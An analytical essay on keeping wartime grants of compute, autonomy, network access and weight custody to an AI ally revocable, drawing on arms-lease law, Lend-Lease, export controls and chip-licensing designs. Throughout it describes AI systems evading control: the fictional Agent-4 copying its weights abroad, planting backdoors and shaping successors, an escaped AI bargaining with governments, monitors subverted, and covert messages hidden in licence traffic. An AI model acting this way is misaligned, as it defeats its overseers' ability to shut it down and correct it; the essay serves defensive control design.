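# Designing Wartime Grants to AI Systems to Be Revocable

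## What would a side at war grant to an AI system, and when can a grant be taken back?

A wartime grant to an AI system is anything a human side in a war gives the system in return for its help, or to make that help possible. It can be computing power, freedom to act, access to networks and weapons, or possession of the file that makes up the system. A grant is revocable if the side that made it has the practical ability, not just the formal right, to take it back without the system's consent.

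No AI system has yet been a wartime ally in this sense, so the case is hypothetical. Armed forces use AI, but as a product. SimPol's *Narratives in the New Battlespace* reports that the US government used Anthropic's model Claude in classified environments for months. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 was a matter between a government and a company. A system with its own aims, which nobody can verify, is the harder case.

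In a hypothetical war, two coalitions are so evenly matched that neither expects to win soon. An AI system could tip the balance because it can find hidden missile launchers in satellite images, plan operations faster than a human staff, and break into enemy networks. One coalition, here called the faction, can have the system's help. The faction's engineers have tested the system and found nothing wrong. This is only weak evidence that it is safe, because leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes. The faction can decide only what to grant its AI ally and on what terms.

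In the 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how an AI system that had escaped its developers might bargain with a government. He said that powers lagging in AI might trade a great deal for the most advanced capabilities. The system could offer them technology, some of it with benefits they could check at once, and ask in return for server farms under its own control. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to agree. Shulman replied that the system could make many arguments, including that another government might take the deal. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who similarly wrote in 2016 that an AI system could send its source code to governments with little to lose.

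Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from domestic politics. Plotters might unwittingly rely on a deceptively misaligned system, one that hides aims its makers never intended, and hold power only until the system seized it from them. Forethought also notes that people are less likely to use a system whose misalignment is obvious, so the scenario requires a faction that is unsure whether its AI ally is misaligned.

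The historical argument comes from the conquistadors. Kokotajlo (2020) compared Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers and faced far larger and richer empires. All three won allies by exploiting local conflicts. Shulman adds that in Mexico, the local peoples who supplied most of the troops against the Aztecs gradually fell under Spanish rule themselves. The AI case differs in two ways. It is worse for the host faction because an AI system, unlike Cortés, can copy itself. It is better if the faction owns every machine its AI ally runs on, since Cortés's allies did not own the ships and gunpowder he depended on.

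The fullest account is a fictional scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, the United States shuts down a misaligned system called Agent-4, which then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries and offers military help. More than a dozen governments cautiously begin to use it for low-stakes tasks. Within weeks, as war approaches, many have put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, finds its pace a bit too fast but says that similar things happen quite often in the war games his group runs. The evidence therefore consists of arguments, analogies, stories and games, which make it plausible that a desperate side would make such a deal but give no usable probability.

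### Four kinds of grant

Compute means the chips, electric power and data centres used to train and run AI systems. With more compute, more copies of a system can work at once. A faction might give an AI system one of its data centres so that thousands of copies can analyse drone video from the whole front.

Autonomy is permission to act without a human approving each step, for example to pick targets for a drone swarm. A side can also grant it gradually, without any formal order. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, recall Ulysses Grant's 1863 plan to march on Vicksburg without supply lines, which led Sherman to predict defeat, and ask whether a commander would stake thousands of lives on a strategy that all his training condemns. A staff that routinely follows AI advice it cannot check has granted autonomy, even if its official rules say otherwise. Rivalry also encourages such grants.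 The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes pressure on US forces to adopt AI faster, when AI is already changing who exercises authority.

A faction that grants access lets its AI ally reach other machines through passwords, keys and network connections. A typical grant would be administrator rights across the army's logistics network, so that the AI can defend the network against intruders.

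Custody of weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, is the strangest of the four. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough compute can run the model. Ordinarily a company or a government keeps the file, and the AI system has no say over it. A faction that expects to lose its capital might let its AI ally keep and guard a copy of itself on servers in a distant bunker, so that the AI can keep fighting after the capital is bombed.

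Compute and access stop being useful when someone cuts the power or the connection, but a copied file stays useful wherever it is stored. A grant of broad access can also become a grant of custody that nobody decided to make, because the system may be able to reach the servers that store its own weights. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 helps run its developer's cybersecurity and obtains a copy of itself abroad by letting the next Chinese theft succeed.

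### Licence, lease and transfer

Lawyers distinguish ways of handing something over by how much the owner gives up. A licence only permits someone to use a thing that stays in the owner's hands. A lease passes possession for a limited time, while the lender keeps ownership and final control. An outright transfer passes ownership as well and leaves the giver with, at most, some promises from the recipient.

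American arms law shows how a grant can be drafted to be revocable. Under section 2796 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, the President may lease weapons to another country for up to five years, plus the time for any major refurbishment before delivery. Every such lease must let him end it at any time and demand the immediate return of the articles. DSCA's *Leases of Defense Articles*, the manual of the Pentagon agency that handles these deals, makes one office responsible for listing each item it must recover, monitoring the items in use, reporting every quarter and seeing that they come back. A buyer, by contrast, owns the weapon and is bound only by promises like those in the transfer conditions that govinfo publishes, such as to use the article only for the agreed purposes unless the President consents, and to guard it about as well as the United States would.

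A second statute requires that leases of the US military's own land and equipment also be revocable at any time. In the text given by FindLaw, however, the responsible official may leave out the revocation clause on finding that the omission "will promote the national defense". This exception is a weakness in war, because an official whose side is losing could quickly make that finding.

A grant to an AI system can use the same paperwork as a weapons lease, but an AI system is a different kind of borrower from a foreign government. A foreign government has embassies and bank accounts and wants the next delivery, all of which give the lender leverage. A leased tank also cannot copy itself, as an AI system might. Where the law does not let an AI system own property, the faction keeps title to the data centre and the drones whatever the AI ally does with them. Whether the faction could get them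 back therefore depends on control, such as who holds the keys and who stands next to the power switch, rather than on title.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, would have AI agents hold property through legal entities called "A-corps", so that the law could see and confiscate it. It argues that without A-corps, misaligned agents would still gather resources, but by less visible means. The proposal needs a court that can enforce its judgments against the agent. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) concludes that without such a court, humans and a stronger AI live in a condition of statelessness. A faction at war is close to that position, because it is both a party to the bargain and the only one enforcing it. Legal title still has some value against outsiders. For example, the titleholder could ask a neutral country's courts to order a hosting company to delete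 a stolen copy.

### A test of revocability

A grant is revocable in fact when five things are true:

1. The faction keeps the right to withdraw it.
2. The faction has means of enforcement that do not pass through the AI ally.
3. The faction can tell whether the withdrawal worked.
4. The revocation delay, meaning the time between the decision to withdraw and the moment the AI ally can no longer use the grant, is shorter than the time the AI ally needs to respond.
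5. Someone with the authority to give the order is willing to give it.

Agent-4 promises its hosts full visibility and the freedom to "pull the plug". This gives them the right to shut it down, but their ability to do so depends on Agent-4's good faith. Rendall and colleagues call relying on plug-pulling a fallacy because a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, could spread copies of itself, talk people into leaving it on, or break into critical systems to gain leverage. A weaker AI ally might be unable to do any of these things, which is a reason to test each grant separately rather than assume that none can be revoked.

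Enforcement and verification tend to fail together. Shulman argues in his interview with Patel that the tools for monitoring and correcting an AI system are software, on computers the system may be able to take over. If it does, the overseers keep receiving favorable reports. Verification can also fail by itself. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the US and Chinese governments both have the right and the will to shut Agent-4 down, and both can switch off the machines they know about. Washington orders every running copy shut down, unaware that China has already stolen one. Beijing then freezes its copies too, but before the shutdown is complete the system secretly sends its weights to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers.

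The condition on delay must also account for any warning the AI ally gets. Let *d* be the revocation delay, *r* the time the AI ally needs to respond, and *w* the warning time before the decision to revoke. The grant is safe only if *w* + *d* < *r*. Agent-4 draws up its contingency plans in September, weeks before the shutdown order, so *w* alone is enough to defeat the order. Fast thinking makes the condition harder to meet. Forethought expects advanced systems to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day, so a one-hour delay would give the AI ally between 30 hours and 15 days of thought. Physical actions such as flying a drone don't speed up in the same way, so *r* stays long for them but shrinks for copying files or sending messages.

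Revoking a grant requires political will. Shulman asks whether leaders would destroy the server farms of a system that had shown it could kill most of their citizens. Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* describes a less extreme obstacle, which is that when rights rest on a general legal framework, a government cannot revoke them for one group without making others fear for theirs. A faction with several AI allies on the same terms might hesitate to cut one off for the same reason, especially since an ally that expects to be cut off has a motive to act first.

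Now take a single grant. A faction gives its AI ally control of targeting for 2,000 attack drones on one front. Each drone flies for forty minutes on a battery, and human crews launch and recharge them. (The figures are invented.)

The right is easy: the order creating the arrangement states that the general staff may end it at any hour.

The stop command alone is a weak way to enforce a revocation, because it travels over the network that the AI ally uses to direct the drones. But the crews can also enforce it. They can be told by field telephone to stop loading batteries, and a drone can't fly again until a crew loads a new one.

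The faction can only partly verify that it has revoked the grant. Crews can count drones on the ground, but they cannot see whether the AI ally has left a backdoor in the targeting software, as Agent-4 does in military systems wherever it gets the chance. To rule that out, the faction would have to keep the drones grounded while it reinstalled everything from a copy made before the grant began.

Taking back the grant is almost immediate for drones on the ground but can take up to forty minutes for those in the air. At Forethought's rates, forty minutes gives the AI 20 hours to 10 days of thinking time, and it would only have to give a flying drone a new target, such as the faction's own headquarters. The faction therefore can't reliably revoke the grant for drones in flight. It can reduce this problem by limiting how many fly at once, or eliminate it by fitting each drone with a separate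 receiver that makes it land.

To revoke a grant, a general may still have to ground 2,000 drones while the enemy watches. That will be easier if human targeting teams have stayed in practice. If the last of them were moved to the infantry months ago, the right to revoke is probably of very little use.

As drafted, the grant is revocable only on paper and for the drones on the ground. With field telephones, clean software, landing receivers and a reserve of trained people, it could be almost fully revocable. Adding custody of the weights would undo that, since no inspection can prove that no other copies exist.

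### What no clause recovers

Even a withdrawal that meets all five conditions takes back only the thing granted. The AI ally keeps what it has learned, which after three months on the front includes unit positions, codes and the habits of individual commanders. The faction can change the codes and move the units, but it cannot easily change its commanders. Withdrawal also doesn't remove copies made in the meantime. When Agent-4 spreads its weights across public platforms and underground forums, American officials clear the major sites, but by then any government with enough compute can run it.

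Money the AI ally has spent on servers, hired hands or bribes is gone too. US arms leases charge the borrower for whatever it loses or destroys, but that works only if the borrower has money of its own. Officials who came to trust the AI ally, or who owe their promotions to its advice, also keep their opinions and their posts after the shutdown, and some will argue for switching it back on.

Successor systems are perhaps the worst case, because they can carry on the AI ally's aims under someone else's grant. Before anyone suspects it, Agent-4 works mainly to steer its developer's research so that the next generation serves Agent-4. Forethought describes a human using the same mechanism: an executive has AI systems build secret loyalties into their successors, which pass them on until the loyalties reach the military. A faction that let its AI ally help train its air defence software would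 have to withdraw that software too, in the middle of the war, and replace it with software the ally had no part in making.

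## Does lending computing power instead of giving it keep it recoverable?

Whether a lender can take back computing power depends on what kind of hold it keeps on the data centre, and some kinds are of little use once the loan goes wrong. Computing power still looks like the easiest grant to take back, because a data centre is a fenced building that cannot be moved, and cutting its electricity stops every copy of the AI ally running in it.

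Title is legal ownership. Possession is physical custody, with one's own guards and technicians on site. Working control is the ability to make the machines run or stop. It comes from the power supply, the network connections and the administrator keys, which are the credentials that let their holder start, halt or wipe any machine. A faction can have title or possession without working control. If the AI ally set the passwords, the faction may own a data centre and surround it with soldiers but still be unable to halt a program without pulling out cables.

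### What the lender has to keep

Legal title to the machines does the least to keep lent computing power recoverable, because no court could enforce it against the AI ally in time. Possession does more, mainly because it puts people near the electrical switches. Controlling the public grid connection is not enough, since data centres have batteries and diesel generators for grid failures, and many store a day's fuel or more. The lender needs breakers, placed between the generators and the machines, that a person can open by hand and no software can close again. The AI ally's machines also need their own circuit, because an officer would have good reason not to open a breaker that also feeds the army's logistics servers.

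Cutting the network leaves the machines running, but the AI ally can no longer direct anything outside or send out a copy of itself. Even before the network is cut, a slower connection makes sending a copy take longer. The Chinese developer Z.AI designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, or learned numbers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte each, those parameters would fill 3 terabytes, which would take four minutes to send at 100 gigabits per second but about 28 days at 10 megabits per second. The lender can therefore use a slower connection to lengthen *r*, the time the AI ally needs to respond, but only for this kind of escape.

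Much of an AI ally's war work can be done over the thin cable, because it takes in far more data than it sends out. For example, the AI might receive terabytes of drone video and send back a few pages of targets. It could still send out a copy of itself a little at a time over a month, so someone also has to monitor the outgoing traffic.

Administrator keys give the quickest and most precise control, since their holder can stop one job and leave the rest running. But they work through software, which a system good at breaking into networks may be able to subvert. Cutting power at the breakers is a surer way to stop the AI ally, though it also stops everything else on the circuit. The lender therefore needs at least the breakers and the outgoing cable, both controlled by people whom the AI ally cannot lock out.

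### Three places to run an AI ally

The faction can run the AI ally on its own premises, rent computing capacity for it from a cloud company, or let the AI manage a site. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Where the AI ally runs | Who controls power and network | Who holds the administrator keys | How the faction stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faction's own data centre | The faction | The faction | Its staff halt the job or open the breaker, in seconds or minutes |
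| A third party's cloud | The cloud company | The company, with some for the faction | It asks the company, which may act in minutes, in months or never |
| A site the AI ally administers | The AI ally, unless the faction keeps manual switches | The AI ally | It sends troops or cuts off fuel, over hours or days |

The first arrangement is the safest, but it tends to erode. Machines fail at night, and the AI ally is better at repairing them than the tired technicians are, so somebody gives it administrator rights to save time. After enough of these concessions, the faction has moved to the third arrangement without deciding to. A single large data centre is also a good target for missiles, which gives the general staff a reason to spread the machines over remote, thinly staffed sites.

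Using a cloud company adds a party with its own interests. This can help, since the company's engineers have not spent months taking the AI ally's advice and may be harder for it to win over. But they take orders from their employer, which may be based in a neutral country and want to keep a paying customer. An AI ally with money could also rent more machines from the same company under another name.

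The third arrangement is close to a gift. Shulman's escaped system asks for this when it seeks server farms under its own control. The faction keeps legal title to the server farms and could still bomb them. Chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed could restore part of the faction's control, if they can withstand tampering.

### What came back from Lend-Lease

The main precedent for wartime lending is Lend-Lease, in which the borrowers took possession of everything they were lent. The National Archives' *Lend-Lease Act (1941)* explains that the Act, which became law on March 11, 1941, allowed the United States to lend or lease war supplies to any nation whose defence it deemed vital to its own. The historian Warren Kimball, in *Lend-Lease Act (1941)*, describes the idea as repayment in returned goods instead of money.

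The Act itself was looser than that. Section 3(b), in the text hosted by San Diego State University, let the President accept repayment "in kind or property" or any other direct or indirect benefit he found satisfactory. Milestone Documents' *Lend-Lease Act* points out how much discretion this gave him. Section 4 was stricter and required every borrower to promise not to pass the goods on without his consent.

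The duty to return things came from the master agreements, which Britain signed in February 1942 and the Soviet Union in June. Each government agreed to return, at the end of the emergency, anything that had not been destroyed, lost or consumed and that the President judged useful to the United States. This clause gave Washington no right to recall anything during the war, but Washington could withhold further shipments. It did so in May 1945, days after Germany surrendered, when officials ordered ships bound for the Soviet Union to turn back, then reversed part of the order almost at once.

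Under the return clause, the United States recovered large, easily identified ships it had lent to the Soviet Union, four to six years after the fighting ended. The US Navy had handed over 28 frigates at Cold Bay, Alaska, in 1945. Soviet crews brought 27 of them to Yokosuka, Japan, in late 1949; the other had run aground. The cruiser *Milwaukee* came back in March 1949, and the last of three icebreakers at the end of 1951.

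Recovering the ships also took bargaining, because the Soviet Union used its possession of them to negotiate. A commission of the four victorious powers, which began work in February 1947, was dividing up the Italian fleet, and the Soviet Union was reluctant to return the American and British warships it had borrowed until it had "full clarity" about the Italian ones it would get.

Many smaller vessels were never returned. The Soviet Navy took over the minesweeper *Astute* in July 1945 and scrapped her in 1960. The US Navy gave her a new hull classification in 1955, while she was serving in the Soviet Pacific Fleet, and did not strike her from its register until 1983, 23 years after she was scrapped.

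Even the frigates were a small part of the whole programme. Milestone Documents puts American shipments at $50 billion and return aid from the British Empire at $6 billion. Britain kept the goods that were in the country or in transit when the programme ended, paying about a tenth of their nominal price, and made its last payment in 2006. Washington and Moscow settled in 1972 for $722 million on roughly $11 billion of shipments.

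Much of the rest could not be recovered, because the borrowers had eaten the food, burned the fuel and fired the ammunition. Some of what survived was not worth the cost of shipping back, and American manufacturers did not want to compete with their own returned goods. Senator Robert Taft had foreseen this in 1941, when he compared lending arms to lending chewing gum, which nobody wants back. The United States had also got what it most wanted from the loan, the defeat of Germany and Japan by largely foreign armies.

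Lending compute has one clear advantage over lending ships, which is that the faction never has to hand over the machines. Computing time, like a fired shell, can't be returned once used, but the lender can keep the hardware that supplies it. The comparison with ships fails on the most reassuring point, the borrower's reason to honour the loan. The Soviet Union returned its borrowed frigates partly because it had other business to settle with the lender and would still be there to settle it in ten years. An AI ally that expects its lender to switch it off has no such reason to honour the return clause.

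### Rented chips as leverage

Since late 2026, the United States has been testing whether a government can withdraw computing power that it neither owns nor holds. Chinese AI companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, so they rent them abroad. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that these companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia.

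In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which administers US export controls, issued guidance temporarily allowing genuine operators of data centres to keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". This was a simple form of revocable grant, since it had no end date and the bureau could end it by announcement. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, observed that the bureau had not defined a genuine operator.

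A much tighter rule took effect on November 19. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by renting machines in third countries. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

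The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure US export law uses for chips. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach it, and Garcia Herrero says it covers almost any AI data centre. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work across several linked sites. The rule also applies when someone transfers chips to a new use, so a data centre that bought chips to serve other customers cannot simply switch to Chinese customers.

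American officials cannot directly switch off a data centre in Malaysia. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", so the threat is to their next purchase of chips. The Chinese tenant loses its machines only when the operator decides that future chips are worth more than the current rent. Revocation therefore takes about three months if the operator complies, and has no time limit if it doesn't.

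One report suggests that renting out computing power gives the lender real leverage over the borrower. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This is a forecast from unnamed sources about a cut that has not fully happened, but those sources are close to the company.

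Control over computing power gives the lender leverage over how fast the borrower advances. Z.AI's 3-trillion-parameter model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, and the new rule could delay it until 2027. But a borrower short of machines learns to do more with fewer. In the meantime, Z.AI released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says matches models three or four times the size.

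Taking machines back also costs the lender's side something, though the early figures are modest. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of the pricing firm Liquid Compute as saying that Asian data centres are trying to find US buyers for their capacity. The firm's index for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 per cent between the end of October and November 24, to $7.19 an hour. Compute is easy to put to another use, so a faction at war could use every chip it takes back from its AI ally for something else the same day.

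If Moonshot lost its leased computing power, it would still have offices, staff and some chips at home, but an AI ally whose copies all run on borrowed machines would stop running altogether when the lease ended. The lender would therefore have far more leverage over the AI than Washington has over a Chinese company, though the AI would also have a far stronger motive to find other machines before then.

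### Keeping the model on the lender's side

On February 27, 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified military work. Here the roles are reversed, because the company is the lender and the military is borrowing a model rather than machines. But the design question is still what the lender should refuse to hand over.

OpenAI gives the military its model's answers but not the model itself. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment, in which military users send requests to a model on remote servers. OpenAI does not install models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as the computer inside a drone. It runs the filters and monitoring around the model, can update them, and keeps full discretion over them. Its own security-cleared engineers work alongside the users.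 It can also terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. If OpenAI had installed the model on drones, it would have little control beyond that right, and the drones could keep flying after it ended the contract.

There are two gaps in this. First, OpenAI describes its right to terminate as depending on a breach, whereas the President can end a weapons lease without one. Second, a cloud service may run on servers outside the provider's own buildings. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* (2026) noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. If a third company owns the servers and they are inside a secure government network, the provider may have administrator access while other people control the power. In its account, OpenAI does not name the owner of the servers or say how quickly it could switch the service off.

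On OpenAI's own research machines, according to its *Control Room*, a central system of that name can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring software marks a job for termination. The next time that job requests output from the model, the machine that would produce it checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay can reach 35 seconds because an outdated permission can stay in temporary storage for that long, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the machines refuse every request until it is working again.

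Thirty-five seconds is short for any army, but at Forethought's rates it gives an AI system between 18 minutes and three and a half hours of thought. It is also long enough to send about 15 per cent of a 3-terabyte file of weights over a 100-gigabit connection, so a quick halt and limited bandwidth work well together.

The countdown to shutdown starts only when someone decides to stop the job, and the shutdown mechanism has to work. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. At the same rates, two and a half hours is between three days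 and more than five weeks of thought. OpenAI has excellent engineers and its data centre was not under attack, so a faction at war should plan for the two and a half hours at least as seriously as for the 35 seconds.

Control Room also covers only research work. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking offline the models it serves to customers. The figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to the Pentagon's service. It also doesn't apply to an AI ally that maintains the faction's own software, because the permission check is itself software, and the faction would have to keep the ally away from it for as long as the loan lasted.

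### What the borrower made in the meantime

Under the American rule, a borrower's work can outlast its lease. The rule restricts chips, but it also removes the export-control category for AI model weights that the previous administration created in January 2025, as Morrison Foerster notes. A Chinese company that loses its rented machines in February keeps every model it has already trained on them.

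A borrower can do a lot of computing even during the 90-day notice period. A data centre right at the threshold, with 760 H100 chips, supplies about 1.6 million chip-hours in that time. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its 2024 model V3 in about 2.8 million hours on comparable chips. The borrower could therefore do more than half of such a training run before the lease ended. A lender that wants to prevent this has to be able to end the lease without notice.

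A faction could improve the lease by requiring its AI ally to store everything on the faction's disks, forbidding it to train new models without permission, and having people outside the ally's reach log each large job. When the lease ended, the faction would at least know what the ally had made and where it was, but would still have to decide what to do with it. TechSpot reports that after the September escape, OpenAI chose not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead, which meant discarding work it had already paid for. A company can absorb that loss. But if the AI ally used the lease to train the system that finds enemy missile launchers, and that system works, the general staff will probably keep using it after taking back the data centre.

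## Can limits built into chips enforce a withdrawal?

In principle, a chip can enforce a withdrawal by itself if it stops working unless it regularly receives fresh permission. A faction would want this most at a data centre that the AI ally runs, where troops might need hours or days to reach the power switches. But the chips must have the feature before the war starts, and most chips now in use lack it.

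The permission has to expire because an operator can block a stop signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that whoever runs a chip controls what information reaches it. An AI ally in charge of the machines could therefore discard an order to shut down, but discarding a renewal would only hurt the ally itself. The paper concludes that a licence that expires is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

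### How a chip asks for permission

Engineers call the scheme offline licensing, because the chip needs no live connection to the authority that grants permission. Somebody can carry the messages in and out on a disk. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a loop that works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, its allowance is zero and it cannot compute.
2. A circuit on the chip produces a random number, which the operator passes to the authority.
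3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret signing key to sign a permission containing that number.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. The public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.
5. If the signature is genuine and the number is the one the chip is waiting for, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the chip stops until it receives a new permission.

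The chip draws a new random number each time and rejects any permission that doesn't contain it, so an AI ally can't record one valid permission and reuse it forever. The number is 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance of its matching any earlier one at about 1 in 10²⁵, even after 36 trillion permissions.

To revoke the grant, the faction stops signing. The revocation delay *d* is the time left on the current allowance, so a one-day licence means a delay of up to a day. A longer licence is more robust to broken communications but increases *d*. If the authority always signs at the last minute, the AI ally has little warning, because it learns of the decision only when the expected permission doesn't arrive.

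The authority's records also help with verification. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a state could prove to others that it had issued no licence for a device. This would show that the device was not running, even if nobody could inspect it. A faction could check its own data centres the same way, without relying on reports from software that the AI ally might control. The method works only for chips with the lock, because ordinary chips run without a licence.

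### From firmware to ten thousand checks

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) proposed an earlier version that put the whole mechanism in firmware, the built-in software that operates a chip. Each licence would be a small file specifying one chip, a number of clock cycles and a serial number. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

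In this version, the chip stores the highest serial number it has used and rejects any licence whose number isn't higher. Random numbers are only a fallback for chips without secure memory. Serial numbers also prevent reuse, but they don't prevent hoarding. An AI ally that had saved ten weekly licences could keep working for ten weeks after the faction stopped signing new ones. Petrie proposes that the authority demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

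Firmware limits could be introduced quickly. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the security features the scheme needs, so an update might add licensing even to chips already sold. Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and a year for deployment in the best case. But the whole scheme depends on a few components. If the manufacturer ever releases firmware with a security flaw, anyone who avoids later updates can keep exploiting it.

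The 2025 design removes that single point of failure by spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block runs its own licensing loop and controls a simple operation that the chip needs for its ordinary work, such as addition or routing data. A block without a licence disables the operation it controls, so the chip produces wrong results. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

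The blocks take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion. He also proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip. Some would not use random numbers and some would not use any cryptography, so that a single mathematical or engineering mistake could not unlock everything.

Petrie's design aims to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more. The main attacker he imagines is a secret private project with a billion dollars. A more ambitious goal is to resist a state that has the chips in its own laboratories. The design is still on paper, and he reports no prototype or trial attack. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already installed would take longer. The scheme would also need the cooperation of the leading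 chip designers, whose products could then fail in a new way, because a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

A threshold of 10,000 chips is better suited to preventing smuggling than to restraining an AI ally. Z.AI's planned 3-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 40 H100s, so an AI ally of that size could keep one copy of itself running by unlocking five ordinary servers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that locks a chip after tampering, relocation or the expiry of a licence. These measures are meant to reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work, not to provide perfect security. An export-control office can tolerate some failures, but a faction trying to shut down a hostile system may not be able to.

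The attacks that the embedded design leaves open, however, are hard for an AI to carry out. Editing a finished circuit takes a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that cuts with a stream of charged atoms, and Petrie expects an attacker to need thousands of precise edits per chip. An AI ally would need human accomplices or robots to make those edits. It would probably do better to search for logical flaws in the blocks or target the authority that signs the licences.

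The licensing loop also opens a small channel out of an otherwise isolated data centre. Petrie estimates that each request carries about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and notes that this may worry people who run sites with no outside connection. If 10,000 chips each made one request a day, sending out a 3-terabyte file of weights would take about 82 years. But a short message to a copy of the AI system elsewhere would fit easily, and a guard could not spot it because encrypted text looks like random numbers.

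### Rules that several allies control

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let chips enforce more detailed rules than "run" or "stop". In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes in or out. A tamper-proof enclosure holds both. If someone tries to open it, the device wipes its secret keys. Its makers could also design it to burn out thousands of microscopic fuses and destroy the AI chip.

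A faction could use the second processor to let its AI ally run but not train any model above a set size. That would address part of the successor problem, which a lease on the data centre does not. However, an AI could get around the rule by building a large system out of several smaller models, each under the limit. The second processor also cannot detect how a result will be used, since the AI ally would run the same computation to find a weakness in a network whether it meant to repair it or exploit it.

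FlexHEG matters most to a coalition. No government would want its war effort to depend on chips that an ally could secretly control, so every member would be able to inspect the design, and changing the rules could require signatures from several states. The members would also have to decide how many of them must sign a licence. Suppose five governments share one AI ally. If one signature is enough, all five must refuse before the system stops, so the most desperate member can keep it running. If all five must sign, a single refusal stops it, so an enemy who captures or bribes one government can disarm the other four. If three must sign, it takes three refusals to stop the system, which guards against one traitor but slows an urgent withdrawal.

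Petrie and colleagues also describe a baseline, a set of computations that a chip will always perform, even after its licence lapses. They compare it to a bill of rights for chip owners. In war, it could keep approved air-defence software running on the same machines after the AI ally lost its permission, which would make withdrawal much less damaging. But mistakes in the baseline are hard to correct because nobody can force an owner to install a new one, so a program approved in peacetime might stay approved even if it turned out to be dangerous.

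An owner could also bind itself by giving the device a rule that even the owner could not lift before a fixed period ended. A government that feared what it might agree to when losing a war could set such a rule beforehand, though only on chips it had already fitted with the device.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect strong physical security and good verification methods to take several years. Weapons are harder still, because someone could replace the chip in a drone once a conflict begins, and they call preventing this a very difficult problem.

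### What chips can do in December 2026

Governments and manufacturers have concentrated on locating chips rather than shutting them down. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The check can usually establish only which country the chip is in. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the technique as a way to enforce export controls. A faction generally knows where its own data centre is, so location checks would help it mainly if someone moved the chips on the AI ally's behalf.

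Nvidia, the main supplier, now accepts tracking but has opposed remote disabling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3 that the company had deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require foreign companies that rent out AI computing to adopt the software. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them.

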